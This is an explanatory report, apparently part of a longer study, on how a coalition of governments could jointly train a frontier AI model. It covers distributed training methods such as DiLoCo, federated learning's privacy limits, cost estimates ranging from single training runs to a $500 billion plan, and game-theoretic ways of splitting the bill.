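In each training step, the chips process one batch of text and update the model's weights. To divide the work, a developer gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different part of the batch. The groups then exchange and average their proposed changes to the weights, called gradients, before any of them starts the next batch. Without this exchange, the copies would end up with different weights.

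Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. This takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5. With 20 million tokens in each batch, the run has 500,000 steps. About 10,000 H100s at 25% utilisation would take 5 seconds per step and 29 days for the whole run.

Now suppose that half of the chips are in another country, at the end of a 10-gigabit link. At two bytes per weight, each site has to send the other 200 gigabytes after every step:

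time to send = 200 gigabytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10 gigabits per second = 160 seconds

The chips would work for 5 seconds and then wait for 160, so the run would take more than two and a half years. Training DeepSeek's V3 this way over home connections, with uploads of 60 megabits a second, would take 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

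Besides fast links, ordinary large-scale training assumes identical chips and a stable pool of hardware under one operator, according to *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet. Computers belonging to several governments may offer neither.

### Building a faster link

The two sites would have to finish the exchange in a quarter of a second to add no more than 5% to the length of the run. That requires 6.4 terabits a second, which is 640 times the speed of the link above, but a single pair of modern optical fibres can carry about 51 terabits a second. Distance adds little delay, because a signal crosses 1,000 kilometres of fibre in about 5 milliseconds.

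Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* analyses a far larger case, in which 23 data centres in the eastern United States, with 10 gigawatts of power between them, would train a model with 72 trillion weights. A 4,800-kilometre fibre network would carry 6,000 terabits a second between neighbouring sites, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Each exchange would take about 220 milliseconds, and a 100-day run would last at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, compared with roughly $240 billion for the buildings and servers.

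Companies have tried this on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data centre buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-weight model across two sites 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus as long as they can get enough power for it. Long links can fail, training across sites needs more complicated software, and every site needs its own permits. A coalition would need those permits, and permission for the cables, in several countries.

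### Exchanging less often

Sites can manage with slower links if they exchange their results less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. Each site starts with the same weights and trains alone for several hundred steps on its own share of the data. It then compares its weights with the ones it started from:

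change at a site = weights at the start − weights after the local steps

The sites average these changes and use the average to update the shared weights, which every site copies before the next round. This "outer update" also has momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. If a weight starts at 1.00 and four sites move it to 1.04, 1.02, 1.03 and 0.99, plain averaging would set it to 1.02. If the weight had also risen in earlier rounds, momentum would take it a little higher. Douillard and colleagues found that plain averaging produced noticeably worse models.

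The main test used a model with only 150 million weights and eight groups of chips that exchanged results every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02, where a lower number means better predictions of text. Standard training with the same computation and number of steps reached 15.30 while communicating 500 times as much. With eight times as many updates, standard training reached 14.72 but took eight times as long.

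Later versions reduce the waiting further. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) sent the model in pieces, let the chips keep training during the transfer, and compressed each number to 4 bits. In a simulation with models of up to 100 billion weights, chips spent 95% of their time computing with links of 1 to 5 gigabits a second, while standard training needed links of 100 to 300 gigabits a second to do the same.

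The table applies these methods to the invented run with its 10-gigabit link.

| Method | Data each site sends | Wait | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange after every step | 200 GB every 5 seconds | 160 seconds | 3% |
| Exchange every 500 steps | 200 GB every 42 minutes | 160 seconds | 94% |
| The same, compressed to 4 bits | 50 GB every 42 minutes | 40 seconds | 98% |
| The same, sent while training continues | 50 GB every 42 minutes | almost none | nearly 100% |

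Even when chips stay busy, a model trained across several groups of them may learn less from each operation. Using results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), a study of DiLoCo at different scales, Epoch AI estimates that going from one group of chips to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute, so a developer would need 1.5 times as much to compensate. If each further eightfold increase in groups required another 1.5-fold increase in compute, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much as a single site.

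### Sites that don't wait for each other

In the original DiLoCo, every site still has to wait for the slowest one at the end of each round. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a paper on reducing this waiting, describes the exchange as brittle when a site lags or briefly fails. Google's newer version, Decoupled DiLoCo, lets each site continue at its own pace. A central program collects whatever results are ready, waits briefly for late ones if there is time, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. A site that drops out can copy the current model weights when it returns.

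*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) tested this by simulating failures in a system of 1.2 million chips. If each chip fails once a year, one fails somewhere every 26 seconds. With eight independent groups of chips, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for standard training that can continue on the remaining chips after a failure. The models had at most 9 billion weights, far fewer than a system of that size would suggest.

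*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-weight model across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. One company controlled the chips and software in all four regions. Data Center Richness, an industry newsletter, concludes that distributed computers can supplement the largest clusters but not replace them.

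### The largest distributed runs

The groups that train over the internet have fewer chips than Google but publish more about their results. As of March 2026, their largest run was Covenant-72B (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Up to 20 participants trained the model at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and at least 70 contributed at some point.

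The method sends only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096. Each takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position. The data sent averages about 0.22 bits per weight instead of the usual 32, a 146-fold reduction. Participants keep the changes they don't send and add most of them to the next round. They trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results.

Lidin and colleagues give the links' limits as 110 megabits a second for sending and 500 for receiving, which seem too slow for the 70-second transfers. Each participant's compressed changes come to about 2 gigabytes, and receiving that much from 19 others at 500 megabits a second would take ten minutes. Receiving it all in 70 seconds takes more than 4 gigabits a second, so the participants probably had good data-centre connections.

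The last column of the next table compares each run with xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, according to a speculative estimate by Epoch AI.

| Run | Weights | Sites at a time | Time lost to exchanges | Training compute | Grok 4's compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | up to 14 | 18% | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | about 8,000 |
| Consilience, 2025 | 40 billion | no figure | no figure | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | about 1,700 |
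| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | up to 20 | 5.5% | 5 × 10^23 FLOP | about 1,000 |

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama 2, a model of similar size that Meta released in 2023, scored 65.6%, though it did better than Covenant-72B on several other tests. Consilience scored 24.2%, no better than guessing among four options. The developers used different data and training methods, so comparing these scores doesn't isolate the effect of distance between the computers. But the scores show that a distributed run can produce a respectable model, about three years behind the frontier.

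The compute used in such runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, four times as fast as in frontier training. At those rates, these runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that volunteers can gather enough chips to sustain this growth, but doesn't think bandwidth will be the obstacle. Governments could provide far more chips than volunteers, so internet projects are a better guide to the communication problems a coalition would face than to the size of model it could train.

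### Work that spreads more easily

In reinforcement learning, most of the chips generate answers to practice problems, and the rest use the scored answers to adjust the weights. The sites that generate answers send back only text. They need a recent copy of the model, but it can be two to five updates old, so they don't have to stop whenever the weights change.

Sending a new copy of the invented 100-billion-weight model to another country, at one byte per weight, takes 80 seconds over the 10-gigabit link. If the site there generates a million answers of 10,000 tokens each, the text is roughly 40 gigabytes and takes another 32 seconds to send back. A thousand of the eight-chip servers from the section on serving costs would take 800 seconds to generate it. The transfers therefore take much less time than generating the text, and the site can make them in the background.

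Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, used this approach to improve a 32-billion-weight model with more than 800 computers. Writing the answers took four times as much compute as adjusting the weights, partly because the company discarded sets of answers that gave the model nothing to learn from. Although the company specializes in distributed training, it chose a single cluster for the model's larger successor when it could get one.

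Several countries could share the production of synthetic data just as easily, since it is also inference. They could also share much of the research before a final run, using ordinary software, because many experiments fit on one site and don't depend on each other from minute to minute. Final runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If a coalition allocated its compute similarly, most of its work might not require chips in two countries to train the same model at once.

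### Combining existing supercomputers

Abecassis and colleagues argue in a memo that existing, planned and attainable computers in Europe and allied countries could together support frontier training within a few years. They add that keeping up with the frontier would probably take significantly more investment.

Europe's public machines can train large models. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes pre-training a model with about a trillion weights on shared public infrastructure, which had seemed unfeasible because of bottlenecks in the model's design and the connections between chips. Its size alone doesn't make it a frontier model. Like DeepSeek's V3, the model uses only some of its weights for each token, so its total size is a poor guide to its training cost.

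Germany's Jupiter alone would need two years and eight months to match Grok 4's training. Four such machines would need eight months if they worked as efficiently as one, or ten and a half with the DiLoCo penalty that Epoch AI's figures imply for four sites. If scientists kept half the machine time for climate models and other research, the run would take 21 months. By then, the frontier would have moved far beyond Grok 4, a 2025 model. Matching the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 would take more than 45 Jupiters.

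Mixed hardware is less of an obstacle than it used to be. DiLoCo needs similar chips within each site but not across sites. Google combined two generations of its own chips, with the slowest group 18% slower than the fastest, and then varied their speeds further. No group stood idle, and the resulting model was about as good as one from a run in which every group waited for the others. Jupiter's Nvidia chips and the AMD chips in Finland's LUMI supercomputer differ more than Google's two generations, because each make needs its own low-level software. Google's test also used a model with only 2 billion weights.

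Standard training would require every computer centre to reserve its machine for the same weeks. Decoupled DiLoCo can use spare hours as they appear. In another of Google's tests, four groups of chips trained continuously while up to twelve more joined for part of the run, simulating computers that are free at night. Training took 38% less time than with the four alone, with no loss of quality. This would help a coalition use idle time, but busy supercomputers have little of it.

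### What federated learning protects

Governments may be willing to lend chips but not medical or tax records. France's supercomputing agency, GENCI, and the University of Bristol are working on federated learning, in which each centre trains on its own data and shares only the changes to the model. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* presents this as a way to pool compute while keeping data within national borders. DiLoCo, a form of federated learning, worked about equally well whether the groups of chips had similar text or different kinds of text, as countries with different languages would.

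The original files stay at each site, so no partner can simply copy the database. But *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), a survey of training on scattered devices, goes too far in calling such methods "intrinsically" privacy-preserving, because the weight changes depend on the data and can reveal something about it. In many models, for example, the weights that represent a rare word get a training signal only when that word appears in the text, so a large change there suggests that the site's data contained it. Averaging over hundreds of steps makes these traces fainter but doesn't remove them.

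The finished model can also leak data. If it has memorised a patient's record, anyone with the weights may be able to make it reproduce the record, wherever the hospital's files are. Cryptography can hide each country's changes to the model until they have been added together, but it doesn't stop the model from memorising records. Random noise can limit what any one record contributes, though too much makes the model worse.

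Secret data also makes cheating harder to detect. Covenant-72B's organisers assigned text to each participant and checked whether that participant's changes improved the model more on the assigned text than on other text. A coalition whose members kept their data secret could not run this test, and a member could train the model to behave badly in ways the others might miss.

Most pre-training text is already public, so a coalition could avoid much of this problem by training the shared model on public text and letting each country tune its own copy on private records. The sensitive data would then affect only weights that never leave the country.

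### One site, a few or many?

Suppose a coalition had 700,000 H100-equivalents, roughly what seven European gigafactories with 100,000 chips each might provide, and wanted to match Grok 4's training compute. The table assumes 25% utilisation and uses Epoch AI's estimate that training needs 1.5 times as much compute for every eightfold increase in the number of sites.

| Arrangement | Compute needed, compared with one site | Length of the run |
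|---|---|---|
| One site | 1 | 33 days |
| 7 sites, dedicated fibre, exchange after every step | 1 | 35 days |
| 7 sites, ordinary links, DiLoCo | 1.5 times | 49 days |
| 70 sites, ordinary links, DiLoCo | 2.3 times | 77 days |
| 700 sites, ordinary links, DiLoCo | 3.6 times | 120 days |

The DiLoCo rows are extrapolations from much smaller models. They may be too pessimistic, because Google's team found that the method compares better with standard training as models grow.

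A coalition doesn't need to put all its chips in one place, though a single site is technically simplest. A few large sites linked by dedicated fibre would train a model almost as fast, and one of them could do the pre-training alone if the fibre was late. Dozens of small sites would be a poor choice for pre-training, but they could still generate answers for reinforcement learning, run experiments and serve users.

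With any of the methods in the table, each site holds a complete copy of the model's weights. If one of the seven members left halfway through, the other six could finish the run, though the remaining work would take about a sixth longer, and the departing member could keep the half-trained model. A thief could also steal the weights by breaking into only the least secure of the seven sites.

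## What would a coalition of states have to spend, and how could it split the bill?

Estimates of the cost of a shared frontier model range from hundreds of millions of dollars to $500 billion. The low figures are for a single final training run, while the highest is the budget for a new company that would have to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Governments need to know which of these they are funding before they can split the cost.

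### The Oxford blueprint

Twenty-nine people signed the November 2025 memo on multinational AI development, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and several researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Abecassis and colleagues compare four ways for "bridge powers" to get advanced AI. These are countries that have good researchers, data and computers but can't stay at the frontier alone.

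| Option | Distance from the frontier | Control over the model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy access to closed models | Several months, and the supplier can restrict access | Weak | Low at first, high over time |
| Use open-weight models | More than six months | Partial | Low |
| Support a national company | Behind | Partial | High, because countries duplicate each other's work |
| Form a partnership | Could reach the frontier | Strong | Shared |

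The partnership would have a few core sites, fewer than it has members. Appointed leaders would run it and make decisions quickly, and member states would oversee them. It would fund many small exploratory projects and a few large training runs. Since it couldn't match American spending, it would look for new methods and focus on making models reliable enough for sensitive work. Countries could join as founding members or, in a smaller role, as research partners.

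The memo projects the costs of the industry's most expensive training run and most expensive computer cluster, but it doesn't estimate a coalition's total budget.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Computer cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

Abecassis and colleagues started from estimates of $480 million for training xAI's Grok 4 and $3 billion for the hardware behind Grok 3, then projected them forward at historical growth rates of 2.4 and 1.9 times a year, respectively. These are costs per project, not annual budgets.

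The projections for 2026 were too high for training runs and too low for data centres. The most expensive known training run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, less than the projected $1.1 billion. At Epoch AI's typical price of $38 billion a gigawatt, the largest AI data centre, at New Carlisle in Indiana, would have cost about $39 billion, nearly seven times the projected $5.7 billion. That projection leaves out buildings and power equipment, and a site can hold more than one cluster, but neither difference is likely to explain so large a gap.

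The memo's plan depends on computers in Europe's gigafactories being ready by 2027, but they are also running late. According to the Good Lobby, a civil society group, bidding closed on 12 November 2026 and the EU chooses the winners in early 2027. Construction can begin only after that. There has been some progress on sharing existing machines, as Canada is to join the European supercomputer programme (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*).

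Seven countries have started something similar on a much smaller scale. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative with the European Commission. It combines public computing capacity with private investment in a single research laboratory, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that the laboratory will be a non-profit and that companies have promised it €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion, with work expected to start in the second quarter of 2027. If €1 billion has to last five years, the laboratory will have about $230 million a year, roughly 2% of what a leading developer spends on research compute.

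### Leicht's $500 billion budget

Leicht wrote *The Moonshot* in June 2026, days after the American order that shut down Fable 5. He says determined governments can read it as a plan, and sceptics can read it as a demonstration that the idea is hopeless because nobody will pay what it would really cost. He expects that "in the real world, none of this will happen". According to Reed, he would rather see allies trade data centres and industrial supplies for access to American models, and treats the joint project as a hedge in case that fails. Replying in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj calls the essay the best thing written on the subject but warns that it could become a case for doing nothing.

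The coalition would probably start with the EU, Canada and Australia. They would set up a company that works like a leading AI developer, run by about seven well-known founders. Each government would appoint a senior official to deal with the company, so that ministries stay out of its technical work. Leicht expects a rudimentary model within months of the first data centres opening and, if all goes well, a frontier model about two years after the launch.

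| Item | Cost over four years | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion | About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, using 5 to 6 gigawatts |
| Political compensation | $80 billion | Help with electricity prices, and payments to host regions and people who lose out |
| Staff | $65 billion | About 3,150 people, and the shares they give up by leaving American labs |
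| Existing firms | $25 billion | About half of the coalition's AI sector, such as Mistral and Cohere |
| Rented compute | $25 billion | Capacity to use until the data centres open |
| Energy and grid | $13 billion | $3 billion for energy and $10 billion for grids and power plants |
| Outside AI agents | $3 billion | Coding agents from other developers for the first 18 months |
| Total | $486–511 billion | |

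Leicht says his compute figures could be far off, but he expects the order of magnitude to be right. At Epoch AI's typical price, 5 to 6 gigawatts would cost $190 billion to $228 billion. Leicht's higher figure includes a premium because the coalition would be new to building such sites and would be buying in a crowded market.

The staff budget looks generous. It includes $40 billion for 3,000 technical staff over four years, or $3.3 million per person per year, ten times the median pay that Cottier and colleagues used for American developers. Leicht reasons that the company would have no promising shares to offer, so it would have to pay in cash. He also sets aside $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at his own rate of $5 million to $8 million a year they would cost only $3 billion to $4.8 billion.

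The $3 billion energy budget looks too small. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for 5.5 gigawatts of computers would cost $3.9 billion a year. If capacity grew steadily from zero over the four years, the electricity would cost about $7.7 billion. Neither error changes the total much.

More importantly, 5 to 6 gigawatts is probably too little to keep the coalition at the frontier, though the $500 billion could buy a strong research programme. In May 2026, forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to have that much capacity by the end of 2026, whereas the coalition would need four years of building to reach it. The coalition's company would have few customers, so it could use nearly all of its capacity for research, while OpenAI used only about half of its compute that way in 2025. If that split continues, OpenAI will have about 2.75 gigawatts for research at the end of 2026, half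 of the coalition's eventual total. If OpenAI's research capacity then grew 2.5-fold a year, it would pass that total by about autumn 2027, long before the coalition finished building.

### Why the estimates differ a thousandfold

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* puts the cost of training one of today's leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars and projects that it will reach several billion within a few years. Both estimates are for a developer that already has the staff, methods and computers, whereas Leicht's figure is for setting up an organisation that has none of these.

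| What the estimate covers | Cost |
|---|---|
| One final training run | Hundreds of millions of dollars, rising to several billion |
| The research programme of a hypothetical follower one year behind | $1.2–2.2 billion |
| One year of a leading developer's research compute | About $10 billion |
| A European "CERN for AI", first three years | $35–40 billion |
| Leicht's project, four years | About $500 billion |

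CFG's *Building CERN for AI* estimates that a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory, would cost €30 billion to €35 billion. That is about $34.5 billion to $40.3 billion at the exchange rate implied by eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* (2026), which equates €10 billion with $11.5 billion.

Most of the gap between the cost of a training run and Leicht's budget comes from the rest of the research and from repeating it every year. If a leading developer's research compute costs $10 billion this year and doubles annually, it will cost $150 billion over four years. Leicht's items for chips, data centres, rented compute and energy total $313 billion to $338 billion, about twice as much. But the coalition would own most of its hardware at the end. If it bought the hardware evenly over the four years, and all of it lost value at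 the rate Cottier and colleagues assumed for chips, the hardware would still be worth a little over half its purchase price. Depreciation would come to about $125 billion, and rent and energy would add $38 billion. The total of $163 billion is close to the leading developer's $150 billion. The other $173 billion of Leicht's budget is for staff, existing firms, outside agents and political compensation.

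The $10 billion starting figure is a conservative estimate. If OpenAI spends half of its $50 billion compute budget on research this year, the same calculation gives $375 billion over four years.

The price of a training run helps an organisation with a research team decide whether to train another model, but it is a poor guide for governments deciding whether to create such an organisation. If they want a dependable model for public services and confidential data, and can accept one about a year old, the follower's budget is the closest guide. They would have to spend that much every year, and the amount would rise with the leaders' spending.

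CFG's budget is about $12–13 billion a year. That would buy roughly as much research compute as a leading developer uses today, but it would not cover growth in later years. The budget also has to cover salaries and buildings. Only Leicht's budget is meant for a coalition that never wants to depend on another country for the best models.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* points out that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will invest more than $700 billion in 2026, an amount no coalition of middle powers could match. Leicht's project would spend an average of $125 billion a year, less than a fifth as much. He considers such comparisons misleading because the American companies are building enough capacity to serve billions of people, while his project would serve very few at first.

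That saving would end if the project succeeded. In the earlier example of a country whose people use agents heavily, inference cost $1.4 billion a year for 10 million users. At the same rate, inference for 200 million users across the coalition would cost $28 billion a year, even with a model smaller and cheaper to run than today's best. Leicht's budget leaves this out, so members should expect to pay for inference on top of that budget once they start using the model.

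### The burden as a share of GDP

The International Monetary Fund estimates 2025 GDP at about $21.1 trillion for the EU, $2.3 trillion for Canada and $1.8 trillion for Australia. Spending $125 billion a year would take about 0.5% of their combined $25.2 trillion.

| | GDP | Yearly payment if shared by GDP | Share of GDP | Share of GDP if it paid for the project alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | $21.1 trillion | $105 billion | 0.5% | 0.6% |
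| Canada | $2.3 trillion | $11 billion | 0.5% | 5.4% |
| Australia | $1.8 trillion | $9 billion | 0.5% | 6.9% |

Canada and Australia could not realistically pay for this alone. The EU could, and sharing the bill with them would cut its cost by only about a sixth. Leicht wants them as partners for other reasons, such as sites for data centres and more bargaining power with the United States.

Governments have spent more than half a percent of GDP in emergencies, so in that sense the total is affordable. Leicht compares the overall price to Germany's special debt packages, and he thinks the $80 billion for political compensation is modest next to the hundreds of billions middle powers spent shielding their economies from Covid and energy crises. But the EU's share would equal about half its annual budget, which is roughly 1% of the bloc's income, so most of the money would have to come from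 national treasuries or new borrowing. Payments would also vary from year to year. If the coalition had to order 40% of everything in one year, it would need $200 billion that year, or 0.8% of GDP.

Leicht proposes that the governments own the company, as European states did with the aircraft maker Airbus, and later sell part of it to private investors. This would give them a return if the company succeeded. He hopes companies will contribute too but advises the coalition not to count on it.

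### Dividing a cost that everyone shares

Cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with dividing gains and costs within a group, has a standard method for this kind of bill. Suppose n countries need a model. Building it costs F, however many of them use it, and country i spends vᵢ a year on its own inference. For any group of countries,

total cost = F + the sum of the members' inference costs

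The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, charges each member the cost it adds when it joins, averaged over every order in which the members could join. Whoever comes first adds F plus its own inference. Everyone after that adds only its own inference, because the model already exists. Each country comes first in one nth of the possible orders, so

payment by country i = F/n + vᵢ

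The EU, Canada and Australia could split the fixed cost by averaging what each would pay across the six orders in which they could join, if the first to join paid all of it. Each comes first in two of the six orders, so each would pay a third, about $42 billion a year. That is 0.2% of GDP for the EU, 1.8% for Canada and 2.3% for Australia.

Under this method, every member pays the same amount because each needs the same model, regardless of its ability to pay. The amount also depends on what counts as a member. If the EU's 27 states joined separately, each of the 29 members would pay $4.3 billion a year. Canada's bill would fall by nine tenths, while Malta would owe more than a tenth of its GDP.

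Members don't have to use this rule to stay together. As long as no country's payment towards F is negative, no group of members can save money by leaving to build its own model. All the payments add up to F, so any smaller group pays F or less. If that group left, it would have to pay all of F itself, and its inference would cost the same either way.

This holds even if one country pays for everything. But it requires F to be the same for every group, and a larger coalition may have to build more sites and pay more political compensation. Under a split by GDP, the EU would pay less alone if having partners raised the total cost by more than 19%.

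### The most a member would pay

Building its own frontier model isn't a country's only alternative. It can also buy access to an American model or run an open-weight one. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, recommend something close to this, arguing that middle powers can compete in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. A country that has this choice will pay no more than the joint model adds:

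most that country i will pay towards F = value of the joint model − value of its best alternative

Both values are net of inference or access costs. The coalition can pay for itself only if these maximum payments add up to at least F.

Suppose the joint model is worth 2% of GDP a year to each member, and the best alternative is worth 1.7%. Each will pay at most the difference, 0.3% of GDP, so together they will contribute no more than $76 billion of the $125 billion they need. No cost-sharing rule can cover the remaining $49 billion, even though every member values the model and none could build it more cheaply alone.

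To justify $125 billion a year, the joint model would have to be worth about 0.5% of the coalition's GDP more than the alternatives. Better quality alone is unlikely to be worth that much, since other countries could buy models that are at least as good. The stronger argument is that a joint model would insure the coalition against losing access to American models. If a year without access would cost 5% of GDP, and the joint model would prevent the whole loss, the chance of such a year would have to be at least 10% to justify the spending. If open-weight models would prevent half the loss, the chance would have to be at least 20%.

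On the same assumption, an 18-day interruption like the one in June would cost 0.25% of GDP, or half of one year's payment. But the coalition would pay for about two years before it had a frontier model, and until then it would have no protection of its own.

What the coalition does with the finished model also affects how much members will be willing to pay. Abecassis and colleagues leave open whether it would license the model, run it centrally or publish the weights. If it published the weights, a country could use the same model without paying, so it would gain nothing by joining. Leicht would let outside countries contribute in return for guaranteed access, but at a lower level than members get and without full voting rights.

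### Shares by GDP, by use or in kind

The next table divides the same $125 billion a year three ways. The last row divides it by population, as a stand-in for usage, with about 450 million people in the EU, 42 million in Canada and 28 million in Australia.

| Rule | EU | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $42 billion (0.2% of GDP) | $42 billion (1.8%) | $42 billion (2.3%) |
| By GDP | $105 billion (0.5%) | $11 billion (0.5%) | $9 billion (0.5%) |
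| By use, if everyone uses the model equally | $108 billion (0.5%) | $10 billion (0.4%) | $7 billion (0.4%) |

A split by GDP is the most practical. Governments already have the figures, they can agree on the shares before spending begins, and GDP is a rough guide to how much each economy stands to gain. Abecassis and colleagues cite the real CERN, whose members contribute in proportion to their means, as a model. The coalition can lower the share for a member with good alternatives. If Canada would pay only 0.3% of its GDP, it would fall about $4.6 billion a year short of its share, and the EU could cover that with another 0.02% of its own GDP.

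Charging by use turns the fixed cost of training into a price for each user. With 250 million users, $125 billion a year comes to $500 per user on top of the cost of inference. If that price led a fifth of them to stop using the model, the rest would have to pay $625 each, because training would cost the same. Use is also unknown in the early years, when the coalition needs most of the money. The coalition would do better to fix the shares of F in advance and charge by use only for inference, which costs more as use grows.

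Countries could pay partly in kind, with computers, data, electricity or staff. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that a member's rights to use the model could depend on the value of what it contributes, but somebody would have to set that value. Renting the 24,000 GPUs in Germany's Jupiter would cost about $420 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. Germany, with a GDP of about $5 trillion, would owe roughly $25 billion a year, so lending the whole machine would cover less than 2% of its share and leave German scientists without the computer.

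A sensible rule would credit each member with the money its contribution saves the project, whatever the member paid for it. A member offering a site with a grid connection that is ready now could earn more credit than one offering an expensive computer with outdated chips. But hosts also gain jobs and tax revenue from a data centre, so other members could reasonably ask for a discount.

European countries already share the cost of smaller machines. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, and six countries are paying for LUMI-AI, a computer in Finland (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*). The contract is worth €387.8 million (Helenius, 2026, *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond*). The Czech Republic is contributing €7.37 million, and its researchers and companies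 will get access (IT4Innovations, 2026, *Czech Republic Gains Access to One of Europe’s Most Powerful Supercomputers*). Its contribution is 1.9% of the contract price, whereas an equal split among the seven funders would have cost it €55 million.

LUMI-AI is easier to share than a frontier model, because a country can take computing time in proportion to what it paid. A member that pays 2% of a model's cost still needs all of its weights, and giving it a copy costs the others almost nothing. The coalition could still give members that pay more earlier access to new versions or more votes, but making a small contributor wait for the best model would take away much of its reason to join.

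## Would the members keep paying, and could they keep getting chips?

Members that agree on their shares at the start still have to pay every year. If a leading developer's research bill doubles annually, a coalition that wants to keep up will have to spend eight times as much in the fourth year as in the first. It will also have to buy most of its chips from American companies while building a rival to American models.

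### A model as a club good

A country free rides when it benefits from something that only others pay for. Free riding is hardest to prevent with public goods such as national defence, which protects everyone in a country whether or not they have paid. A trained model is what economists call a club good, which people can share but can also withhold. Another country can use the model without leaving less of it for the others, although it needs its own chips to run it. The coalition can keep that country out by refusing to share the weights.

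In *An Economic Theory of Clubs*, Buchanan (1965) asked how many members a club should have. Each new member of a swimming club lowers the others' share of the cost but makes the pool more crowded. The club should therefore grow until the saving from one more member just offsets the added crowding. If the good never gets crowded, the club should keep growing without limit.

New members can use a model's weights without hindering the others, but they make it harder for a coalition to reach decisions. Suppose equal members split a bill of $125 billion a year. Going from two members to three saves each of the original two $20.8 billion, while going from ten to eleven saves each of the original ten only $1.1 billion. If each new member cost every existing one $1.25 billion a year, through slower decisions and more sites to guard, the coalition should stop at ten. Essential Scholars (2023) explains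 in an introduction to Buchanan's work that more members can also justify a bigger swimming pool. Similarly, a larger coalition might choose a larger research programme instead of lower payments.

Once the coalition publishes the weights, it can no longer exclude anyone from using the model. Even before that, outsiders could train their own models on its answers, and a departing member could keep its copy. Members still have a reason to keep paying, because the coalition has to build a new model every year, and a country that stops paying doesn't get the next one.

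The coalition would still have to be willing to withhold its model from the rest of the world. Abecassis and colleagues argue that members with different interests would find this hard. If the coalition shared the model, outsiders would benefit but have less reason to join.

### Why large members tend to pay more than their share

When an alliance can't exclude anyone from its benefits, its largest members usually pay a disproportionate share of the cost. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, explained this with two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Each buys more defence only while the extra is worth its cost to that country alone, and each benefits from whatever the other buys.

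The same reasoning applies to shared research. Suppose a unit of research costs $3 billion. When the two countries already have q units, another is worth 12 − q billion dollars to the large country and half as much to the small one. On its own, the large country would buy nine units and the small one six. If both benefit from all the research, the large country still buys nine, and the small one buys none because nine is already more than the six it would have paid for. Nine is too few for the two countries together, since another unit would be worth $4.5 billion to them and cost only $3 billion. They should continue to ten.

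Olson and Zeckhauser's remedy is to split the cost of each additional unit in proportion to what it is worth to each member. If the large country pays $2 billion per unit and the small one pays $1 billion, both want ten units. Splitting the cost by GDP has the same effect if a model's benefits are proportional to GDP.

Their evidence came from NATO. In 1964, the United States spent 9% of its national product on defence, Germany 5.5% and Luxembourg 1.7%. The rank correlation between a member's size and the share it spent was only moderate, at 0.49. Portugal, which was fighting to keep Angola, spent 7.7%. Zeckhauser later pointed to a similar pattern in OPEC, where Saudi Arabia, the largest producer, had to make disproportionately deep cuts to keep oil prices up. But *Retests on the Theory of Collective Action* (Kwon, 1998) found that by the 1970s the model no longer predicted contributions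 to international organisations.

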